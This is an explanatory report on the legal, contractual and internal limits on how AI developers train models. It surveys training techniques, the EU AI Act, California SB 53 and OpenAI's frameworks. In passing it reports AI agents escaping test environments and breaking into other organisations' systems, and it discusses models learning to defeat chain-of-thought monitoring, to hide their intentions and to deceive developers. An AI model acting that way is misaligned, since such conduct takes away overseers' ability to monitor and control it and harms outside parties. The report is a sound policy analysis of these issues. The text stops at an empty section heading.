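# Are AI developers free to use any training technique? Legal, contractual and internal limits on how models are built

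## What the claim says and how training techniques are combined

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. A training technique is a method that changes the weights or supplies the signal for changing them. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, combine many techniques in a single model. Critics of the industry often complain that hardly any rules bind these companies. Applied to training, this complaint becomes the testable claim that AI developers are free to use any training technique they like.

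### From raw text to a finished model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its methods in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that its larger model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months. Developers of the leading closed models publish far less about how they train, so DeepSeek's methods are the better example to examine.

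Training starts with pretraining. Software splits documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which shrinks as the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. DeepSeek pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers, starting with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthening them in stages to a million. Its engineers filtered mass-produced, templated pages out of the web data because models that learn from such text can deteriorate. Pretraining can still include synthetic data, which is text that a model generates on purpose for training. Pretraining for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, included about 10 trillion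 tokens of it.

A pretrained model continues text but does not dependably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by applying the same kind of loss as pretraining to curated pairs of prompt and response, as the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains, so that the model learns to produce the response when given the prompt. People once wrote most of these responses, but now other models often write them. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA took worked answers in mathematics and science from Kimi K3, mathematical proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competition code from GLM-5.2, all from Chinese developers. Training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, is known as distillation. The choice of teacher affects the results. When NVIDIA used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the main teacher for an earlier model,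 gains in reasoning levelled off after one pass through the data, whereas with Kimi K3 they continued over several passes.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction becomes the score. When a program can check the answer, developers use RL from verifiable rewards. For example, with NVIDIA's set of 2,847 competition programming problems, software compiles the model's code, runs it against tests, and awards 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

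Both DeepSeek and NVIDIA turn scores into weight changes with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For this reason, the builders of the open model Olmo 3 removed prompts that their model already solved too often, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes.

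Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no test that a program can run. For these, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which scores attempts against a written rubric. Reinforcement learning also improves its judging. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations.

Graders also differ in which parts of a response they evaluate. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. When NVIDIA trained a model specialized in video, it gave no task reward to responses that failed to mark off their reasoning correctly, and it cut the reward for a correct answer by up to 5% if the reasoning was long. So some rewards already depend on the form and length of a model's reasoning, but not on its content.

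Developers now also use RL to train models on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. NVIDIA allowed up to two hours for each attempt at terminal, software-engineering and search tasks. DeepSeek built a platform of sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model can run commands. A single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these sandboxes at once.

The remaining problem is to get all these skills into one set of weights. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RL, and combined more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own response, the relevant specialist supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each token, and training lowers

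$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist number $i$, $w_i$ is the weight that the engineers give that specialist, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the specialist's.

Other developers combine the same techniques in a different order. Meta trained *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) with on-policy distillation and then RL. The K2-Horizon team merged the weights of its specialists directly and repaired the merged model with more fine-tuning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training specialists, including one for human preference, distilling them into a generalist and then running further RL.

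AI agents have also begun to do some of the design work. In an experiment in *Autodata* (2026), an agent produced 2,800 training prompts for a model with 4 billion weights. After RL on those prompts, the model scored 0.441 on a test of legal reasoning. A copy trained on the same number of prompts from a standard method scored 0.377, and a model about a hundred times larger, without the extra RL, scored 0.404. GPT-5 assigned these scores as a check on the judge used in training, and both judges ranked the three models in the same order. Designing the data for one small run is a much more limited task than planning the training of a frontier model.

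### Being allowed and being able

A developer may be allowed to use a technique and still find it useless or too expensive. Techniques interfere with each other. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA found that RL on a single type of task caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while RL on all 21 of its task environments together gave steady gains. With the later Nemotron 3.5 Super, a stage of software-engineering training damaged the model's handling of very long inputs. The model scored 33.5 on RULER-1M, a test with inputs of a million tokens, until NVIDIA added a recovery stage that raised the score to 81.0. Cost also limits the choice of techniques. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU hours to generate synthetic data, equivalent to running roughly 560 GPUs for a year, for models of at most 32 billion weights.

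None of this is a limit in the sense used here, because nobody imposed it. Other techniques are so easy to implement that a rule may be the only thing stopping a developer from using them. For example, showing a grader the model's reasoning along with its answer takes very little engineering.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim, "no rules", is that no rule of any kind limits the choice of technique. The closest statements in public debate are jokes about regulation in general, which don't mention training techniques. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to remark that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). On Democracy Now!, an interviewer reminded the physicist Max Tegmark that he had called AI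 the only American industry "less regulated than sandwiches". Fortune's writer adds that Russell's line has become less true since California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025. Even if an industry has very few rules, one that changes how a developer trains is enough to refute "no rules".

A more careful version, "no bans", holds that no law forbids a training technique in itself. No prominent author seems to defend it in those words, though some legal writing could be used to support it. Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that the main American statutes on copyright, patents and trademarks do not define "training data" or "model weights", and that the United States has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act. A statute that does not define such terms is unlikely to single out a training technique. But copyright law can apply to the copying of a book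 without defining training data, so "no bans" could be true even if the law stopped a particular training run.

In the last version, "no lasting limits", limits exist but developers can drop them at will. A Controlplane Labs blog post, *They Asked for Regulation*, comes closest to this version. It describes SB 53, a California law, as combining standards that companies define for themselves with legal accountability for keeping them. The post alleges that within six weeks a company had cited its own ambiguous wording to avoid its own safety protocol. The post is a polemic from an obscure source and should be treated with caution. Even if its account is accurate, the company read a commitment narrowly, which is not quite the same as dropping it. A limit that stayed in force after the developer wanted to drop it would refute this version.

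### What a rule can limit, and how

Much of what people call AI regulation concerns a model's training data, computing power, capabilities or uses rather than the technique used to train it. For example, a Californian act in force since January 2026 and a European template both require developers to disclose what they trained on, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*. Neither requirement limits which form of RL a developer can use.

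Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made proposals that combine limits on technique with other kinds of limit. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, summarises them. He wants export controls on chips (computing power), tests before release for dangerous abilities (capability) and a ban on designing biological weapons with AI (use). He also wants a crackdown on distillation and a speed limit on the use of AI to automate AI development. Only those last two are about technique, and they are proposals, not law. Some limits fall into more than one category. For example, a contract that forbids training on a rival's outputs restricts both a source of data and a technique.

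Limits also differ in how they work, and five kinds cover the ground:

- A *prohibition* forbids the technique, whatever precautions the developer takes.
- A *condition* allows the technique once the developer has done something else, such as assess the risk, install a safeguard or obtain approval.
- A *disclosure duty* leaves the choice alone but obliges the developer to tell a regulator or the public about it.
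- A *self-imposed rule* comes from the developer, which can usually amend it.
- A *private right* belongs to someone outside the company, for example an author with a copyright or a rival with a contract. The holder decides whether to enforce it, and may sell permission instead.

Legal and internal limits can overlap. A company's own policy starts as a self-imposed rule, but if a statute penalises the company for breaking it, the policy gains some of the force of law.

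A useful test of whether a rule matters is whether the developer would have chosen another method without it. DeepSeek trained all skills together in one mixed RL stage in earlier models. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, which it says avoids the loss of performance that mixed RL often brings. If a law had banned mixed RL that year, DeepSeek would have complied without changing its plans. By the same test, a disclosure duty limits technique only when a developer gives up a method rather than report it.

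The test has two weaknesses. A rule that has no effect today may have one later if a forbidden method becomes profitable, so a failed test shows only that the rule makes no difference for now. And outsiders can seldom see what a developer would otherwise have done. *Olmo 3* (2025) releases every stage, checkpoint and data point of its model, but that is rare. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) surveys the technical reports of five leading model families and finds that synthetic data is central to their agent training, but that the developers provide neither the data sets nor a detailed account of how they made them. The best available evidence is usually a change of method soon after a new rule, or a developer's own statement of its reasons.

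### A plan to test the claim on

Suppose that a developer intends to build its next frontier model in six steps. The developer and the plan are invented.

1. Pretrain the model on web text and books.
2. Fine-tune it on the outputs of a rival's model.
3. Run RL with a grader that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer.
4. Run RL with a probe's reading as the reward. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, off the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works.
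5. Run RL on long agent tasks with access to the network.
6. Let AI agents design the next training run.

Most of this plan is close to documented practice. Step 1 is ordinary pretraining with books added to the mix. Step 2 resembles NVIDIA's use of three other developers' models, although rivals differ in what they permit, and companies with closed models object to distillation much more strongly. NVIDIA's two-hour tasks are a precedent for the length of the tasks in step 5, but the plan adds a connection to systems that the developer does not control.

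Steps 3 and 4 depart further from the published recipes, and people who worry about safety object to them more than lawyers do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Long's *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique* quotes his advice to train on a model's final output and never on the method that produced it or on the tool people use to inspect that method, because the model would learn to defeat the inspection.

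Step 6 fits the definition of a training technique only loosely, because an agent that drafts a plan doesn't change any weights. It is on the list because the agent may choose the data, tasks and graders, which shape the signal that does change the weights. *Autodata* documents the data part of that job, in a model with 4 billion weights. The hypothetical developer would give the agent the rest of the job too, so a trained system would decide which of the other five techniques to use next.

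## What the EU AI Act makes developers disclose about their methods

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to record how they trained a model and why they chose those methods. This is mostly a disclosure duty. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand to see the record. A voluntary Code of Practice adds a condition and one narrow prohibition.

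### Which models and companies the Act covers

The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with 1 billion weights crosses this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

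The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning the danger that a highly capable model causes large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Training a model with 100 billion weights, all active on every token, on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model over the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and can try to show that the model is an exception. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

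A developer can't do much to stay under the threshold by changing technique, such as by replacing some pretraining with synthetic data. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, the total includes computation used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model as well as to pretrain it.

The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has the same duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Research and development before a model reaches the market falls outside the Act, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the privacy association IAPP. A developer therefore has to document the training of any model it sells, but has nothing to document if it tries out a technique and never sells the result.

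### What the Act requires in writing

The basic duty is in Article 53, which requires a developer to write and maintain "technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include "training methodologies and techniques, the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

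The required disclosures cover a training recipe in quite some detail. For reinforcement learning, a full answer would describe what the graders reward. Developers must also give the "rationale", meaning their reasons for choosing their methods. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires, where applicable, a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

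However, the annex does not specify how much detail developers must give about a technique. They must provide this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A developer could accurately describe step 3 of the six-step plan as "reinforcement learning with model-based graders" without disclosing that the grader reads the model's reasoning.

Few people will see the documentation, because developers only have to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, and the officials who receive it must keep trade secrets confidential. Businesses that build products on the model get a different set of documents, which do not have to describe training techniques. The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers who release their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk.

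Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, secure them against theft and attack, report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate risks, including risks "that may stem from the development" of the model. The article does not mention any training technique, so a method matters only if it makes the model more dangerous or makes the danger harder to assess.

An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), comes closer to naming techniques. It bans the sale of AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists "data cleaning" and "refusal training", which teaches a model to decline requests, among the possible safeguards. Both are training choices, but a provider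 may use filters on the finished system instead. The same recital states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. So even where EU law prohibits a type of product, it leaves the training methods behind it legal, which favours the "no bans" version of the claim.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's wording is general, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Under this chapter, developers disclose information about their training methods mainly so that the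 AI Office can judge those tests and safeguards.

A company that signs the chapter writes a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk in general, and a Model Report for each model. It normally gives the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office does not have to request this report, as it does the technical documentation under Article 53.

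Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe, at a high level, how it built the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its earlier models. The comparison helps a regulator notice new techniques, but it would not reveal a practice the developer had always followed, such as letting its graders read the model's reasoning.

Measure 7.3 is mostly about risk assessment and safeguards, but it also requires the report to outline the techniques that the developer intends to use over the next six months to develop the model further, including any use of other AI systems for that purpose. The AI Office can therefore learn of a method before the training run that uses it. A developer that later changes its plans has not broken the measure, since it had to report only what it intended.

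Measure 7.5 concerns developments that could change the risks or weaken existing safeguards. It covers new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, and training techniques that make it easier to spread a training run across distant computers. It also covers information about how well safeguards still work, for example if the model's chain of thought has become harder to read. The measure leaves developers free to make reasoning less legible, as long as they report it.

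Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must review its safety framework at least once a year, and earlier if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason is a material change in how it develops models, if the company can foresee that the change will make the risk from a model unacceptable. A company that began letting AI agents design its training runs would have to consider whether that was such a change.

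### A condition and a narrow prohibition

Measure 4.2 goes beyond disclosure. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and reassess them before proceeding. Because the measure covers development, it could in principle stop a training run.

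Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework, usually as tiers of dangerous capability with a margin for error, and judges its model against them. Outside evaluators often contribute evidence, and the developer must justify in the Model Report its decision to proceed. It does not need the AI Office's approval first, but the Office can question its reasoning afterwards and use its legal powers if it disagrees.

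Measure 4.2 mostly limits training techniques according to how capable they make a model. The Code allows developers to include a model's tendencies in their criteria but does not require it. If two training methods produced models equally skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, tiers based on capability alone would put both models in the same tier, even if one method had also taught its model to hide its intentions.

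Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent outside evaluators access to their models and prohibits signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. A model trained on a set of test questions may learn to pass that test without becoming any safer, which would make the evaluators' next results worthless as evidence of safety.

This rule probably changes what developers do. A record of prompts that got past a model's safeguards is excellent material for refusal training, so without the rule a developer would have good reason to use it. The rule restricts a source of data for both fine-tuning and RL, but developers can still use either method with other data. The evaluators can also waive the rule. It is a small limit on training, and it binds only companies that have signed.

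### What the six-step plan would have to disclose

Suppose that the invented developer has signed the Code, that its model passes 10^25 FLOP, and that it intends to sell the model in Europe. Its documents would have to cover the following:

| Step | Technical documentation under the Act | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretrain on web text and books | The method, the reasons for it and the origin of the data | Differences from earlier models (7.1) |
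| 2. Fine-tune on a rival's outputs | The method and the source of the outputs | Differences from earlier models (7.1) |
| 3. RL with a grader that reads the reasoning | What the grader rewards | Any loss of legibility (7.5) |
| 4. RL with a probe's reading as the reward | The use of the probe and the reasons for it | Any effect on safeguards that rely on the probe (7.3, 7.5) |
| 5. RL on long agent tasks with network access | The method and what the tasks reward | A judgement that the risk is acceptable (4.2) |
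| 6. AI agents design the next run | The resulting design choices, once a model trained that way is on sale | The plan itself, if it falls within six months (7.3), and perhaps a review of the framework (1.3) |

None of the six steps is prohibited. The developer could carry out the whole plan, describe it truthfully and comply with every disclosure duty in the table, as long as it judged the risks acceptable.

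The wording matters in Step 3 because training against a grader that reads the reasoning might leave the text readable but no longer an accurate account of what the model is doing. A developer could then claim that legibility had not declined. On a better reading, Measure 7.5 would still require disclosure, because it gives legibility only as an example and covers anything relevant to whether safeguards work. The AI Office would have to insist on that reading, which it could do only if it already suspected there was something to ask about.

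For step 2, the public summary may matter more than the confidential papers. The Commission's template for the summary has a part on synthetic data, where developers name any models on the market that generated it. The rival could learn there that a developer had trained on its outputs. The next sections cover what the rival could do about that and the copyright and privacy duties that apply to step 1.

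It is unclear whether the Act covers step 6, because the developer might never sell the agents that design its training runs. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital also excludes models used solely for research and development before they go on the market. A developer could argue that its research agents fall under that exclusion, but nobody has tested the argument in court.

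### Signatories and everyone else

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

A developer that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It must also document its training techniques, because Annex XI of the Act requires it. But it does not have to provide a Model Report in the Code's format or a six-month outlook, and it has not promised to keep evaluators' test runs out of its training data. The Commission could decide, case by case, that a developer's alternative is inadequate without equivalent promises.

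A signatory that left the Code would likewise be free of its specific commitments, but would have to persuade the Commission that it complied with the Act in some other way. This makes the Code harder to drop than a purely internal policy, which counts against the "no lasting limits" version of the claim, although no major developer appears to have tried to leave.

### Enforcement since August 2026

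The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to take a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments made in the Code.

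The Commission's power to request measures could, in theory, apply to a training technique. If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it, and can make binding any commitments the developer offers in response. For example, a promise to stop rewarding a model based on its reasoning could become binding. The Commission has not yet used this power on any developer's training.

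The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The Commission had gained the power to request this information less than a month before the letters went out.

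The Commission then turned to a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. The Commission wrote to both companies in October. On 6 November it sent further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

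It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting its reach because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

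The dispute matters for step 5 of the plan, RL on agent tasks with network access. On the official's reading, the developer could run such training without interference from the Commission as long as the agents stayed inside the training environment. The Act would apply once they reached someone else's systems, which gives the developer a reason to isolate the environment but not to give up the technique. On the lawyers' stricter reading, the Act might not apply until the developer put the model on sale, even if the agents had already reached other systems.

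In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, four months into enforcement, the Commission had announced no fines and no orders about how to train models.

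### Can a confidential report change a method?

The best argument that disclosure rules can influence how models are trained is that developers must be ready to justify their choices. Suppose that letting a grader read the model's reasoning would improve test scores by a fraction of a percent. An engineer could otherwise make this change without consulting anyone, but under the Act the company has to be ready to explain it to a regulator that can fine it for a misleading answer. A signatory also has to explain why the model's safeguards still work. The company may find it easier to leave the reasoning ungraded than to justify the change for such a small gain.

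Hiding the technique also carries some risk. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes, and the engineers who build a grader know what it takes as input. Because the Model Report covers the next six months, officials can raise objections while a developer can still easily change its plans. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years may give up a method it doesn't badly need.

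The argument weakens as the technique becomes more valuable. If reading the reasoning made a model much better at its tasks, a developer could report the method, assert that the risk was acceptable by its own criteria, and keep using it. Neither the Act nor the Code lists techniques that officials should reject. The developer has usually finished training by the time officials receive the Model Report, so an objection could mean repeating months of work, and an official would need strong evidence to demand that.

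The AI Office also has few staff to find such evidence. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to read technical documents from dozens of companies, many of which pay their researchers far more than a public body can. Developers also can't report behavior they haven't noticed, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

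Confidentiality encourages candour, because a company can describe its methods without revealing them to competitors, but it also removes the pressure that customers, journalists and outside researchers might apply if they knew. The public summary of training content has the opposite effects. A developer planning step 2 has to expect its rival to read the entry on synthetic data, which seems more likely than a confidential report to Brussels to make the developer choose another teacher model.

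The disclosure duties probably discourage developers from using techniques that bring small benefits and are awkward to explain, but do little to deter them from using techniques they consider essential. This judgement is based on developers' incentives, because direct evidence is lacking. The companies' replies to the August questions about how they train are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company reconsidered a method while writing them.

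## What American and Chinese rules say about training methods

The European Union requires developers to document their training methods but mostly leaves the choice of method to them. California's main law on frontier AI makes developers publish a safety policy and penalises them for breaking it, so a voluntary promise about training can become legally binding. It doesn't require them to describe their training methods. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but Congress has not. China regulates training data and the content that models produce. None of these rules bans any step of the six-step plan outright.

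### Who California's law covers and what they publish

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier frontier-model bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to design a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 500 billion weights, all active, trained on 33 trillion tokens would use 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just short of the threshold. Later fine-tuning and RL count towards the total, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so a long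 RL run could push the same model over. The EU's recital mentions computation used to generate synthetic data, but California's definition does not, so a developer that trains on a rival's outputs can apparently benefit from the rival's computation without counting it.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models are this large now, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the law covers developers wherever they are based, as long as people in Illinois can use their models.

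SB 53's heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and internal use of its models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

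Training technique is not one of the ten subjects. A developer must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", but most of the training is over by then. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments. Unlike the documentation the EU requires, this report does not have to describe training techniques.

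Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If a developer has assessed the risk of using AI agents to design training runs, as in step 6 of the plan, officials might learn about those agents from the summary.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

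A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident involve physical injury or catastrophic harm. The exception, which is also the kind most relevant to training, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. If an RL run produced this behaviour, the developer might have to report it before anyone outside the company had used the model.

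The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in this definition, because nobody was hurt and a break-in alone does not count. OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would place a condition on training itself, which the original law does not.

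SB 53 also protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds graders may not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

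The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, far below the EU's maximum fine. A large developer would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a state lawsuit than about the penalty.

### How a promise about training becomes enforceable

Suppose the invented developer writes in its framework that its graders will never read a model's reasoning. SB 53 did not require this promise, but once the developer publishes it, the law requires the developer to keep it as part of the framework. If the developer's engineers then carry out step 3 of the plan, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that the training harmed anyone. If the developer also publicly claims to be following its framework, that false statement is a second violation. The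 developer might argue in court that the promise has nothing to do with catastrophic risk and so is not legally part of the framework, but a rule meant to keep models from hiding dangerous behaviour seems close enough to the law's purpose.

The developer can avoid all this by not making the promise, or by making a vaguer one. If it promised only to "take care to preserve" readable reasoning, a violation would be very hard to prove. It can also put the promise in a blog post, where the duty to comply does not apply. SB 53 still forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely described its practice and changed it three months later would probably be safe.

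A developer that has already made the promise can withdraw it without anyone's approval. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but on a plain reading, it could start the forbidden training weeks before telling the public. This supports the "no lasting limits" version of the claim.

In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to prevent behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. The Controlplane Labs post appears to refer to this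 dispute. It is hard for the attorney general to prove a violation when the developer both writes the rule and explains what it meant.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for legal purposes that is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI identifies the new document as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework required by the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the older framework, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI (2026) described the new document as applying relevant parts of the older one to specific regulatory obligations.

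The division matters because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now said which document that is. If a promise about training appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to keep that promise. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices. No court has ruled on the question.

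OpenAI's Governance Framework does not restrict any training technique. If a model's risk is too high even with safeguards, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that approval could be refused, but the document does not say that training would then stop. One criterion for the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can reliably evade monitoring of its chain of thought. This criterion applies to the finished model's abilities, so it does not limit which training methods OpenAI can use, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

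The sentence most relevant to step 5 (RL on agent tasks with network access) is in a security table, under insider threats: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress means outgoing network connections. Taken literally, the sentence covers training as well as use, but "by default" allows exceptions.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its process to models it has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". Its internal coverage is therefore limited to the risk that the law gives as an example, and applies only in some cases. OpenAI may well comply anyway, because SB 53 requires a description of its approach and sets no minimum standard for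 it. A developer using unreleased agents to design training runs could use similar wording and leave most of that work outside its framework.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

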